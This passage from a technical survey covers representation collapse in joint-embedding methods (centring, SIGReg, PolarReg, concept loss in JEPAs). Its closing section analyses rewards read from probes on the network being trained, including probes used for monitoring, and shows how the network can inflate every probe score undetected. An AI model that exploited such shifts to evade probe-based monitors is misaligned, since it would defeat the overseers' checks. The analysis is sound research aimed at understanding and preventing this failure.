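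With sharpening alone, one output can dominate for every image. If the target scores are always (2, 0, 0), a low temperature turns them into almost exactly (1, 0, 0), and the online network only has to learn that constant output. Centring prevents this because subtracting the average (2, 0, 0) leaves (0, 0, 0). But the softmax of three equal scores is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so centring alone permits the opposite collapse, to a uniform distribution for every image.

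Sharpening counteracts the uniform solution by amplifying any remaining differences between an image's scores. Suppose one image's centred scores are (0.1, −0.05, −0.05). At a temperature of 1, the target is about (0.37, 0.32, 0.32), which is barely different from uniform. At 0.04, it is about (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), which gives the online network a definite target for that image.

If every image has exactly the same scores, however, sharpening has no differences to amplify. The centred target is uniform at any temperature, and an online network that also outputs a uniform distribution receives no gradient. Collapse is therefore still an equilibrium under centring and sharpening, though an unstable one, whereas VICReg gives collapse a higher loss than a healthy representation.

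### A likelihood needs a term for spread

One can also try to derive protection from a probability model. Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, treats the embedding $z_c$ of the visible part of an input and the embedding $z_t$ of the target part as one draw from a joint distribution, and trains the encoders to make the observed pairs likely. The loss is the negative logarithm of a pair's joint probability, which splits into two terms:

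$$\mathcal L = \underbrace{-\log p(z_t \mid z_c)}_{\text{conditional}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(-\log p(z_c)\big)}_{\text{marginal}}$$

The first, conditional term rewards prediction. Huang argues that a standard JEPA optimises only this term, and that the second, marginal term adds the missing control over how the embeddings spread out.

The obvious implementation does the reverse. If $p$ is a Gaussian with mean zero whose covariance matrix $C$ comes from the batch itself, the loss for a joint embedding $z$ is, up to a constant,

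$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{mean}\big(z^\top C^{-1}z\big) + \tfrac12\log|C|$$

In one dimension, $C$ is the mean of $z^2$, so the first part is 1/2 whatever the scale. The second part falls without limit as the embeddings shrink. Huang identifies this failure, the "Mahalanobis Trace Trap", and proposes several remedies. One reverses the sign of the second part, so that training maximises the volume the embeddings occupy. Others use a mixture of Gaussians with learned centres.

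Fixing the Gaussian in advance would not make the likelihood rule out collapse. The density is highest at the Gaussian's centre, so the marginal term would reward moving every embedding there. The loss has to compare the distribution of a whole batch with the target distribution, not just score how likely each embedding is.

### LeJEPA's case for a Gaussian target

VICReg and Barlow Twins constrain only variances and correlations, and many poor representations satisfy those constraints. An encoder could send a million images to the four corners of a square, a quarter to each, and incur no penalty while distinguishing only four groups. In $d$ dimensions, $d+1$ points are enough to avoid the penalty. *LeJEPA*, by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, proves that matching any finite number of moments (averages of powers, such as the mean and variance) does not determine the distribution, and notes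 that VICReg already exhibits shortcut solutions.

Balestriero and LeCun therefore ask which complete distribution is best for unspecified later tasks. Their answer is the isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same variance in every direction.

The argument for equal spreads starts with a linear probe trained on frozen embeddings with a penalty $\kappa$ on large coefficients. The penalty shrinks the coefficient along a direction with spread $s$ by the fraction $\kappa/(s+\kappa)$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and spreads of 1.9 and 0.1, a task that depends on the weak direction loses half its coefficient. With both spreads equal to 1, any task loses only 9%. Whenever spreads with the same total are unequal, some task does worse than it would with equal spreads. But a task that depends on the strong direction in the unequal example loses only 5%, so equal spreads are best only for limiting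 the worst case.

A second result is that, for probes without a penalty, the total variance of the coefficients is proportional to the sum of $1/s$, which is 10.5 for the unequal spreads and 2 for the equal ones. This is a weaker reason to want equal spreads than it appears, because rescaling the features does not change least-squares predictions made without a penalty. Noisier coefficients therefore do not by themselves mean worse predictions on similar inputs.

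Neither result singles out the Gaussian. That comes from nonlinear probes, such as one that predicts the label at a point $q$ by averaging the labels of all training embeddings within a small radius $r_0$. If $\eta$ is the true label function, $p$ the density of the embeddings and $K$ their dimension, the bias of this average is approximately

$$\frac{r_0^2}{K+2}\Big(\nabla\eta(q)\cdot\nabla\log p(q) + \tfrac12\Delta\eta(q)\Big)$$

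The first term arises because neighbours on the denser side of $q$ outnumber those on the other side. Squaring the bias and averaging over points makes the part that depends on $p$ proportional to the Fisher information,

$$J(p) = \int \|\nabla\log p(z)\|^2\,p(z)\,dz \;\ge\; \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1})$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Equality holds only for a Gaussian, and for a fixed total variance $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1})$ is smallest when all directions have equal variance. *LeJEPA* gives a similar argument for kernel regression, which weights neighbours by distance, although there the Gaussian minimises an upper bound on the worst-case bias.

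The proof assumes smooth densities and label functions, a small radius, and test points from the same distribution as the training points. Its most important assumption is that the gradient of the label function averages to zero and is equally strong in every direction, which amounts to knowing nothing about the tasks. If useful tasks tend to depend on some directions more than others, the conclusion no longer follows.

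### How SIGReg compares a batch with a Gaussian

Directly testing whether a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions is Gaussian takes too much computation. LeJEPA's penalty, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), instead tests one-dimensional projections of the points. It relies on the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which two distributions are identical if and only if their projections onto every direction are identical.

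At each training step, SIGReg does the following:

1. Draw a fresh set of random unit vectors, or slices. *LeJEPA* recommends starting with 1,024.
2. Project every embedding in the batch onto a slice $a$, which gives $N$ numbers $x_j = a^\top z_j$.
3. Compute their empirical characteristic function, $\hat\varphi(t) = \frac1N\sum_j e^{itx_j}$, which encodes the shape of their distribution.
4. Compare it with the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, $e^{-t^2/2}$, using the Epps–Pulley statistic

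$$T(a) = N\int \big|\hat\varphi(t) - e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\,w(t)\,dt$$

5. Average $T(a)$ over the slices.

The weight $w(t)$ shrinks for large $t$, and 17 values of $t$ are enough to approximate the integral. SIGReg easily detects complete collapse. With the weight in the published code, a batch of 256 identical embeddings at the origin scores about 105, while 256 draws from a standard Gaussian average about 1.06.

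It can also detect shapes that variances and correlations miss. Suppose the first coordinate $u$ is Gaussian and the second is $u$ or $-u$ with equal probability. The points form an X, but the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so VICReg's penalties are zero. Projected onto the diagonal, half the points land exactly at 0, which would not happen with a Gaussian. *LeJEPA* placed such an X in two of 1,024 dimensions and moved 100 points by gradient descent on the penalty. Ten new slices per step were enough to turn the X into a Gaussian cloud.

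If the statistic averages $(\text{mean})^2 + (\text{standard deviation}-1)^2$ instead, the method becomes VICReg in the limit of many slices. Adding higher moments would detect some differences between distributions that the mean and standard deviation miss, but the gradients of those moments become unstable. The gradient of the Epps–Pulley statistic with respect to each projected point, however, has a fixed bound that does not depend on the distribution.

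The full loss gives SIGReg a weight of $\lambda$, 0.05 by default, and gives a prediction term a weight of $1-\lambda$. The prediction term is the squared distance from each view's embedding to the average embedding of the larger crops. The method uses no stop-gradient, predictor or target network.

The Cramér–Wold theorem requires projections to match in every direction, but training samples relatively few. *LeJEPA* proves that if the projections match exactly on $M$ slices, a bound on the average mismatch over all directions falls as $M^{-2\alpha/(K-1)}$, where $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of the embedding density. In 64 dimensions with 1,024 slices, that factor is 0.64 for $\alpha = 2$ but about one in a million for $\alpha = 63$, so the guarantee is strong only for very smooth densities. In the paper's experiments, drawing 16 new slices at every step worked better than using thousands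 of fixed ones.

These theorems describe what SIGReg measures and which distribution minimises it, but they do not prove that training reaches a Gaussian when the prediction term conflicts with SIGReg.

### LeJEPA's results

LeJEPA avoided complete collapse in a wide range of settings. Around 50 small architectures from eight families all reached 91.5% to 95% accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A 1.8-billion-parameter model also trained smoothly. Adding a slow target network gave vision transformers a small gain, but no run needed one to avoid collapse.

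Accuracy still depended on the settings. With a large vision transformer on ImageNet, accuracy ranged from 72.20% to 74.72% across batch sizes from 128 to 1,024 images. Accuracy was 53.06% when one of four views was a large crop, compared with 75.08% when four of ten were.

On ImageNet itself, the best reported linear evaluation is 79%. The paper also compares its models with I-JEPA, an image JEPA that relies on a slow target network, and with a later version of it called I-JEPA + STOP. Average accuracy over eight other datasets was:

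| Labelled images per class | LeJEPA, 304M parameters | LeJEPA, 660M | I-JEPA, 632M | I-JEPA + STOP, 632M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.55% | 31.58% | 30.20% | 32.05% |
| 10 | 60.95% | 60.70% | 60.51% | 62.92% |
| All | 79.48% | 77.56% | 78.50% | 80.70% |

These averages are close to a tie, and the later I-JEPA leads in every row, although *LeJEPA* claims that its method consistently outperforms I-JEPA. LeJEPA trained for 100 epochs and I-JEPA for 300, so the results better support a claim of similar accuracy with less training. When trained directly on a small specialist dataset of 11,000 galaxy images, LeJEPA outperformed DINOv2 and DINOv3, much larger successors of DINO that had been trained on natural images.

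### Does SIGReg reach its target?

Das and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg is too weak to make embeddings Gaussian. They generated 1,000 batches of 256 Gaussian embeddings in 64 dimensions and set the passing threshold at the SIGReg score that 95% of the batches fell below. They then confined batches to a random subspace and adjusted the points by gradient descent to minimise SIGReg. Every batch restricted to 48 dimensions passed, with a lower score than any true Gaussian batch. Of the batches restricted to 32 dimensions, 90% passed.

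The reason is that sampling noise hides the missing dimensions. If the embeddings fill $r$ of $d$ dimensions evenly, the variance of their projections differs from slice to slice, and that difference itself has a variance of

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

For $r = 48$ and $d = 64$, this is 0.010. But the measured variance of 256 true Gaussian values also fluctuates between samples, with a variance of about $2/256 = 0.008$, which is nearly as large. More slices do not help, because neither quantity depends on their number. A batch of 1,024 lowers this second variance to 0.002, and SIGReg then rejects the 48-dimensional batches.

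This experiment exaggerates the problem for training. Das and Chaudhari adjusted all 256 points together, whereas an encoder processes each image separately and trains on a new batch at every step. By their formula, at a batch size of 256, the expected SIGReg score for independent draws from a 48-dimensional Gaussian is about 30% higher than for a full Gaussian. The average gradient therefore still pushes the encoder towards using every dimension, even when a single batch cannot reliably show that some are unused.

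Their measurements of trained encoders are more direct evidence. They use the participation ratio, $(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, which, like effective rank, equals $m$ when the variance spreads evenly over $m$ directions. On Tiny-ImageNet-200, a set of small photographs, a LeJEPA encoder with 64-dimensional embeddings had a participation ratio of 22.6 after 40 epochs and about 40 after 200. A Gaussian target would give 64, so the embeddings had not become isotropic, though they had not collapsed.

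A strong opposing force would have the same effect as a weak SIGReg, so a low ratio does not establish that SIGReg's weakness is the cause. Das and Chaudhari identify such a force in the matching term.

### Why matching conflicts with a Gaussian

In an isotropic Gaussian, an embedding's length carries no information about its direction. Matching creates a link between them. If all views of image $i$ have length $\rho_i$, the matching term is proportional to

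$$\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i$$

where $D_i$ measures how much the directions of the views disagree. Suppose a clear image has $D = 0.1$, an ambiguous one has $D = 0.5$, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. Giving the longer embedding to the clear image costs $4\times0.1 + 1\times0.5 = 0.9$. The opposite assignment costs 2.1. The overall distribution of lengths is the same in both cases, but the matching term prefers short embeddings for ambiguous images. Because ambiguous images tend to lie between classes, length then depends on direction.

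In a real network, the embeddings of an image's views do not have exactly the same length, but the formula was within 5% of the true value for 91% of images in a trained 64-dimensional encoder. As predicted, embeddings in LeJEPA's encoders become shorter as they move away from the average direction of their class.

To find out whether this link is useful, Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties for three properties that together define an isotropic Gaussian:

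- the lengths follow the chi distribution, which is the distribution of the length of a standard Gaussian vector;
- the directions are uniform on a sphere;
- length and direction are independent.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy averaged over three runs was 78.92% with SIGReg and 79.98% with all three penalties, which enforce the Gaussian more fully. Removing the independence penalty relaxed the Gaussian target and raised accuracy to 81.00%. This one-point gain on one dataset is modest evidence against the target, but the theoretical case for the target assumes tasks with no preferred direction, and real image classes may not meet that assumption.

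An embedding's length also helped indicate whether its image would be classified correctly. For a later ImageNet encoder trained without the independence penalty, a linear classifier was correct on 76.7% of all validation images and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest embeddings.

### PolarReg

Das and Chaudhari's alternative, PolarReg, keeps the penalties on length and direction. For lengths, it sorts the values in a batch and compares them with the corresponding quantiles of the chi distribution. For directions, it computes the cosine between the mean embeddings of every pair of images, sorts these cosines, and compares them with the values expected for random directions. Cosines between random directions have mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Embeddings confined to fewer dimensions have larger cosines on average, so this penalty rejected every low-rank batch that SIGReg had accepted.

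PolarReg's target rules out collapse even without independence. Das and Chaudhari prove that if the lengths and directions have the required distributions, every eigenvalue of the embeddings' second-moment matrix lies within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1. For 256 dimensions, a sharper bound puts the eigenvalues between 0.88 and 1.12. The paper's title suggests a larger disagreement with LeJEPA than the method does, because embeddings that meet the target still have nearly equal variance in every direction.

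The final version of PolarReg uses a stop-gradient. At each step, it calculates where each embedding should move to satisfy the two penalties, treats that position as a constant, and penalises the squared distance to it. For small moves, the resulting gradient matches that of the two penalties with their strengths rescaled. Unlike SimSiam's stop-gradient, this one mainly removes the need to retune those strengths for each batch size and dimension. The protection against collapse comes from the target position, which already reflects how the whole batch should spread out.

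The table shows the ImageNet linear evaluation results reported by Das and Chaudhari. VISReg is a variant of LeJEPA that uses a different test for the projections. iBOT extends DINO by also predicting masked patches.

| Method | Epochs | Base vision transformer | Large vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 100 | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| PolarReg | 100 | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| VISReg | 400 | 75.7% | 77.0% |
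| PolarReg | 400 | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| DINO | 400 | 78.2% | – |
| iBOT | 400 | 79.8% | – |

After 86 epochs, PolarReg's large model matched VISReg's final accuracy, and the paper bases its claim of 4.7 times fewer epochs on this result. The 1.8-point improvement in its abstract is also over VISReg, since the comparison includes no 400-epoch LeJEPA run. Among the base-sized models, DINO and iBOT, which still use a stop-gradient and a slow target network, score higher than every method that relies on a penalty on the distribution of its embeddings.

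## Can a representation avoid collapse and still lose or move a particular concept?

A representation can avoid collapse and still lose a concept, because the penalties and diagnostics described so far measure how much a representation varies, but not which properties of the input it varies with. Suppose each input has three independent yes-or-no properties: shape, size and colour. An encoder with two outputs sets the first to +1 or −1 according to shape, and the second to +1 or −1 according to size. The embeddings occupy the four corners of a square, so they pass the earlier checks on variance, correlation and effective rank. Yet no probe (a simple function that predicts a chosen concept from a network's activations) can recover colour from them better than guessing would.

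*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) reports trained networks that avoided collapse but lost a particular concept. Each small image had a predictable moving background and a corner patch that displayed one bit. A coin flip reset the bit at every step, and the bit determined which action earned a reward. A JEPA trained to predict the next image's representation had an effective rank of about 40, but a linear probe read the bit with only 51% accuracy. Enlarging the representation from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised the accuracy only from 51.0% to 55.8%. The same encoder kept the bit perfectly when trained to reconstruct the pixels, so it was capable of representing the bit.

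### Matching altered views discards colour

Methods that match two altered views of an image penalise any feature that the alterations change. *Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a recipe for ImageNet photographs that randomly shifts the colours and turns the image grey with probability 0.2. If a method alters the two views independently, exactly one is grey in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs.

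Let shape and colour each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let a grey image have colour 0. An output that copies the shape always agrees across views. An output that copies the colour differs by 1 in the 32% of pairs where only one view is grey, which adds 0.32 to the average squared distance even without the colour shifts. The shape output has variance 1 and the colour output has variance 0.8, so neither has collapsed, but the matching loss is lower for shape. If the encoder has enough shape-like features to fill its outputs, the loss does not push it to represent colour.

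Losing colour information makes a classifier less sensitive to lighting, but it is harmful if the task is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. How much colour information a real network loses also depends on the layer, because the representation before the projector may retain some that the projector's output has lost.

### Latent prediction can favour slow distractors

A JEPA trained on video predicts the representation of a later frame, so training favours features that are predictable over time. If a feature has variance 1 and correlation $\rho$ between consecutive frames, the best linear prediction of its next value from its current one has a mean squared error of $1-\rho^2$. This error is about 0.02 for a slow feature with $\rho = 0.99$, 0.75 for a faster one with $\rho = 0.5$, and 1 for a coin flip made independently at each frame, where $\rho = 0$. All three features have the same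 variance, so a variance term does not favour one over another.

Vlad Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, tested this with 17-frame videos of a dot moving in a square. The network received the first frame and the dot's 16 displacements (the actions) and predicted the representations of the later frames. The background was either random noise or a CIFAR-10 picture, and it either changed at every frame or stayed fixed throughout the video. The researchers prevented collapse with VICReg's variance and covariance terms or with SimCLR's contrastive loss, then trained a linear probe to read the dot's position from the representations.

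Both versions worked well with no background or a changing one. Both failed with a fixed background, even though the researchers tuned the settings separately for each background type and brightness. Pixel reconstruction still worked when the background was up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

Sobal and colleagues explain the failure by describing a solution with zero loss, in which the encoder copies noise values from the background and the predictor passes them through unchanged. The values stay the same within a video, so the prediction error is zero. They vary independently between videos, so the variance and covariance terms are also zero if the values are scaled up enough. Replacing two of the 512 copied values with the dot's coordinates would also give zero loss, because the actions determine where the dot goes. The network can therefore reach zero loss whether or not it encodes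 the dot's position.

In a second experiment, each video had three dots. The known actions moved one, unknown actions moved another, and the third stayed still. The researchers also tested inverse dynamics, which trains a network to work out the action from the representations of two consecutive frames. The table gives the error in the dots' positions within a square with sides of length 1.

| Training | Known actions | Unknown actions | Stationary |
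|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg terms | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| None (random weights) | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The VICReg version located the stationary dot but did worse than a network with random weights on the controlled one. The SimCLR version had the same error on both moving dots, and even a network trained on the true positions had an error of 0.180 on the unpredictable one. This suggests that the SimCLR version encoded where the moving dots started but did not use the actions to follow them.

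In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias with SIGReg. They trained LeWorldModel, a JEPA that predicts the next representation from recent frames and actions, on a simplified game of Pong. The game has a fast ball, two bats that the actions control, and a slowly changing score. Six numbers describe its state, not counting velocities, and the representation had 192 dimensions, so lack of space cannot explain the losses below. A probe error of 0 means perfect recovery, and 1 means no recovery.

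| Training | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| SIGReg, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| SIGReg, tuned settings | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| SIGReg with a stop-gradient on the target | 0.174 | 0.331 | 0.007 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

With default settings, training erased the ball and the bats, which even a network with random weights had preserved. Tuning the settings largely fixed this on Pong, but on a golf game it lowered the average error only from 0.763 to 0.760. The stop-gradient also helped on Pong, but it raised the average error on a third game from 0.394 to 0.645. MotionJEPA adds a network that encodes the pixel differences between consecutive frames, and trains the frames' representations to predict that encoding. Its average error on the golf game was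 0.061.

### An unpredictable feature can survive if it predicts others

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that a JEPA selects features as a set, so a feature's own predictability does not settle whether it survives. They assume that the regulariser fixes the representation's entropy, which is roughly how much information it holds. The best encoder then keeps the set $S$ that maximises

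$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

where $Y_t(S)$ is the set's values at time $t$ and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

Suppose a coin flip sets a traffic light at every step, and a cyclist's next move depends only on the current light. Knowing the current light doesn't help predict the next light, and knowing the cyclist's current move doesn't help predict the next move, so each feature alone scores 0 bits. Together they score 1 bit, because the current light determines the next move. But two unchanging bits of background take up the same space and score 2 bits, so they would displace both the light and the move.

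Levy and colleagues tested the idea on collages of CIFAR-10 pictures, using a representation with only three dimensions. A probe could read a random light more easily when the light had more influence over which of two pictures changed next. In another test, they strengthened the predictive link between two pictures, and the probes became less accurate on a separate pair whose behaviour had not changed. A network can therefore lose a concept because something unrelated has become more predictable. The theory also fits Pendharkar's result, since his bit did not help predict anything else in the image.

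### Predicting actions protects only some variables

Inverse dynamics seems likely to preserve the variables that actions affect, because a network cannot identify an action from representations that omit its effects. In the two experiments above, it preserved the controlled dot and the bats but lost most other things, including the stationary dot, the score and the ball. Karmann and colleagues add that the method needs action labels and may not suit actions whose effects appear only after a delay.

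A representation can lose a variable even when the action controls it. In one of Pendharkar's tests, the action changed the bit, and an inverse-dynamics term brought average probe accuracy to 67%, with one run of three reaching 100% and the others staying near chance. When the bit did not depend on the action, accuracy was 52%. Giving the predictor the action as an extra input also left accuracy at 52%. A reward-prediction term preserved the relevant bit perfectly, and accuracy was still 77% when only 2% of the steps had reward labels.

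In *AVL-JEPA*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a narrower loss of information, in which actions with different physical results produce nearly identical predicted changes in the representation. They call it causal dynamics information collapse. Penalties such as SIGReg and VICReg cannot detect it, because they depend only on the distribution of the encoder's outputs and not on which action led to each one. If the images are diverse, that distribution can show no sign of collapse even when the representation contains little information about the actions' effects.

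The method has two stages. The first adds an inverse-dynamics term to LeWorldModel. The second adds noise to the current image and trains the network to predict the same clean target. The network could easily become insensitive to noise by ignoring more of the image, so the second stage keeps the action loss but freezes the layers that predict the action.

Qiao and colleagues compared 12 action sequences from each of 100 starting states in TwoRoom, a simulated navigation task. They calculated the rank correlation between differences in the predicted representations and differences in the physical outcomes. The correlation rose from 0.346 for LeWorldModel to 0.508 after the first stage and 0.531 after the second, so most of the gain came from predicting actions.

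The results are different for planning with noisy images. The table shows success rates on PushT, a simulated pushing task.

| Training | No noise | Moderate noise (0.05) | Strong noise (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 96.0% | 65.3% | 15.3% |
| With action prediction | 95.5% | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| With noise training | 91.6% | 91.2% | 31.3% |
| With both (AVL) | 96.0% | 95.3% | 81.5% |

LeWorldModel reached 96.0% without noise, so its representation already contained enough about the effects of actions to plan well on this task. "Collapse" is therefore too strong a word for what it had lost. The larger gain was in robustness to noise, which action prediction alone did not provide when the noise was strong. The study trained each model only twice and tested it only in simulation.

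### A representation can keep every variable but mix them

A representation can also contain all the relevant information without giving each variable its own coordinate. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) distinguish this mixing from information loss with two measurements. For the first, they train a nonlinear decoder to recover the true state. For the second, they match each coordinate to one true variable and average the correlations. On OGB, a simulated control task, a JEPA called PLDM scored 0.989 on the first and 0.485 on the second. PLDM combines VICReg-style penalties with inverse dynamics, so neither safeguard prevented mixing.

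The paper proves that varied actions can rule out mixing. For $d$ variables, the theorem requires at least $2d+1$ actions that affect the variables in sufficiently different ways, along with an encoder that keeps all the information about the state. Each learned coordinate then corresponds to one true variable, possibly in a different order and on a different scale. If the noise in each variable is Gaussian, the theorem requires the actions to change both each variable's average next value and the size of its noise.

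In simulations, the average correlation rose from 0.857 with five actions to 0.959 with fifty. The simulations used a modified JEPA with a contrastive term and a separate transition model for each coordinate, so a standard JEPA might not produce the same results.

### The prediction loss does not fix the coordinates

The freedom to mix variables follows from the prediction loss itself. Suppose an encoder $f$ and a predictor $p$ have zero error, so that $p(f(x)) = f(y)$ for every input $x$ and target $y$. *Social-JEPA* proves that any invertible matrix $A$ gives another perfect pair:

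$$f_A(x) = A f(x), \qquad p_A(z) = A\,p(A^{-1}z)$$

The new predictor undoes the change, makes the old prediction and applies the change again. The result is $A\,p(f(x)) = A f(y) = f_A(y)$, so the error is still zero.

Suppose a room is represented by $(c, b)$. The concept of interest, $c$, is +1 if the door is open and −1 if it is closed, while $b$ is +1 if a lamp is on and −1 if it is off. The door never moves and the lamp switches at every step, so the perfect predictor turns $(c, b)$ into $(c, -b)$. A fixed probe reads the door's state from the first coordinate.

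Rotating the representation by 90 degrees turns $(c, b)$ into $(-b, c)$. The matching predictor then reverses the first coordinate and keeps the second, and it is still perfect.

| Door, lamp | Rotated representation | Fixed probe's reading | Refitted probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | (−1, +1) | −1, wrong | +1, right |
| +1, −1 | (+1, +1) | +1, right | +1, right |
| −1, +1 | (−1, −1) | −1, right | −1, right |
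| −1, −1 | (+1, −1) | +1, wrong | −1, right |

The fixed probe is now right half the time, no better than guessing, because it reads the lamp with the sign reversed. A probe refitted to the second coordinate is always right. The network has lost no information, and its loss, variances and effective rank are the same as before. After a rotation of only 30 degrees, the fixed probe reads $0.87c - 0.5b$, which still has the correct sign for every input. Errors begin at 45 degrees, and at 180 degrees every reading is wrong.

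### Variance terms and finite training limit this freedom

When the prediction error is not zero, the change multiplies each error vector by $A$. The new loss lies between $\sigma_{\min}^2$ and $\sigma_{\max}^2$ times the old one, where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest singular values of $A$. A rotation's singular values are all 1, so it leaves the loss unchanged at any level of error.

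Variance and covariance terms rule out most other linear changes to the outputs. If the outputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, applying a matrix $A$ changes their covariance matrix to $AA^\top$, which is the identity only if $A$ is a rotation or reflection. VICReg can also restrict rotations if the variances are unequal. With variances of 1 and 4, for example, a 45-degree rotation creates a covariance of magnitude 1.5, which VICReg penalises. LeJEPA's isotropic Gaussian target is unchanged by any rotation. These limits apply to the layer that the penalty acts on. If a projector follows an encoder that ends in a linear layer, the projector's first layer can undo any invertible linear change to the encoder's output before the penalty is applied.

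Weight decay doesn't select a particular rotation either, because rotating a layer's weights leaves their sum of squares the same. Two runs that start from different random weights can therefore end with different coordinates. *Social-JEPA* tried moving a probe between two trained networks, and accuracy was 51.70% with a fitted linear translation and 49.59% without one. These results do little to show how different the networks' coordinates were.

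Within a single run, a few small steps may not move the representation far enough for a fixed probe to fail. If gradient also flows through the target, the prediction loss doesn't directly push the representation towards a pure rotation, because such a rotation leaves the loss unchanged and the gradient in that direction is therefore zero. But learning new features can still rotate the old ones as a side effect, and the prediction loss doesn't rotate them back.

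## What corresponds to collapse when a reward is read from the network being trained?

A self-read reward is a score computed from the activations or outputs of the network being trained. If the reward is the output of a fixed probe, training optimizes the network to raise that output, whereas a prediction loss does not favor any particular probe output.

In reinforcement learning, a network produces outputs, receives a number (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to produce those that scored well. Reading the reward from the network itself appeals to researchers when a quality is hard to check automatically. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted a language model to correct its own false claims. Having a larger model check every correction with web searches was expensive, so they trained probes to predict the larger model's judgments.

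### Two ways to raise the reward

Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ produces output $y$, and let $r_\theta(y)$ be the score read from the network for that output. The average reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r_\theta(y)$. The weights appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{policy term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{score term}}$$

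The policy term changes which outputs the network produces, while the score term changes the score of a fixed output. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives this formula for any average whose parameters affect both the sampling and the quantity averaged. An ordinary reward, such as whether a program passes its tests, has no score term, because the network's weights do not affect the result for a given program.

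*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) applies the formula to probes that detect an unwanted concept, so training minimises the score instead of maximising it. If the score is attached, gradient flows through the probe and both terms remain, whereas detaching the score treats it as a constant and leaves only the policy term.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses an attached score. It generates answers with the current model and backpropagates a probe's score on those answers into the model. Fel and colleagues describe this method as keeping both the score term and the term for the probability of the answers, but its stated loss doesn't include the second term, so it appears to use only the first.

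### A reward that is high for everything

Suppose a network chooses between actions A and B with equal probability, and a probe gives them logits of 1.386 and −1.386. The sigmoid $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns these into scores of 0.8 and 0.2, so the reward favours A. Now suppose both logits increase by 5 while the action probabilities stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.8 | 0.998 |
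| Score of B | 0.2 | 0.974 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.986 |
| Gap between the scores | 0.6 | 0.025 |
| Probability of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average reward has nearly doubled, but the network behaves as before. This is analogous to complete collapse because the score is almost the same for every output and close to the best possible value.

An attached score pushes the network in this direction. The derivative of the average reward with respect to a common offset is the average of $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.16 at the start and positive at every offset. The derivative with respect to the difference between the two action logits is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.15$, so the push to inflate both scores is at first about as strong as the push to choose A. After the shift, the push to choose A falls to 0.006.

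The gap matters here rather than the high average, because subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the expected policy term unchanged, as Schulman and colleagues note. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning is slow when a reward barely separates the outputs a network is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. The paper measures separation by the variance of the reward, which falls from 0.09 to 0.00015 in the example. Its lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a set amount grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so the bound rises about eightfold. The theorem assumes a fixed reward, so applying it to a self-read reward after the shift is an inference.

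Some training methods would undo the shrinkage in the reward gap. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for each question, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. With equal numbers of A and B, the normalised rewards are +1 and −1 both before and after the shift, so learning can continue. But after the shift, any other part of the reward counts for more. Suppose A is longer and has 0.05 deducted for its length. Before the shift, A still scores higher than B, 0.75 to 0.2. Afterwards it scores lower, 0.948 to 0.974, and the division magnifies the wrong preference.

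The usual checks for collapse can miss the shift. If a linear probe has weights $w$, adding the vector $5w/\|w\|^2$ to every activation raises every probe logit by 5 but leaves the variances, covariances and centred effective rank unchanged. The next layer can cancel the added vector by changing its bias, which keeps the network's output probabilities the same. Many reinforcement learning methods also penalise the network for moving these probabilities away from those of the starting network, but this penalty does not change if the probabilities stay the same.

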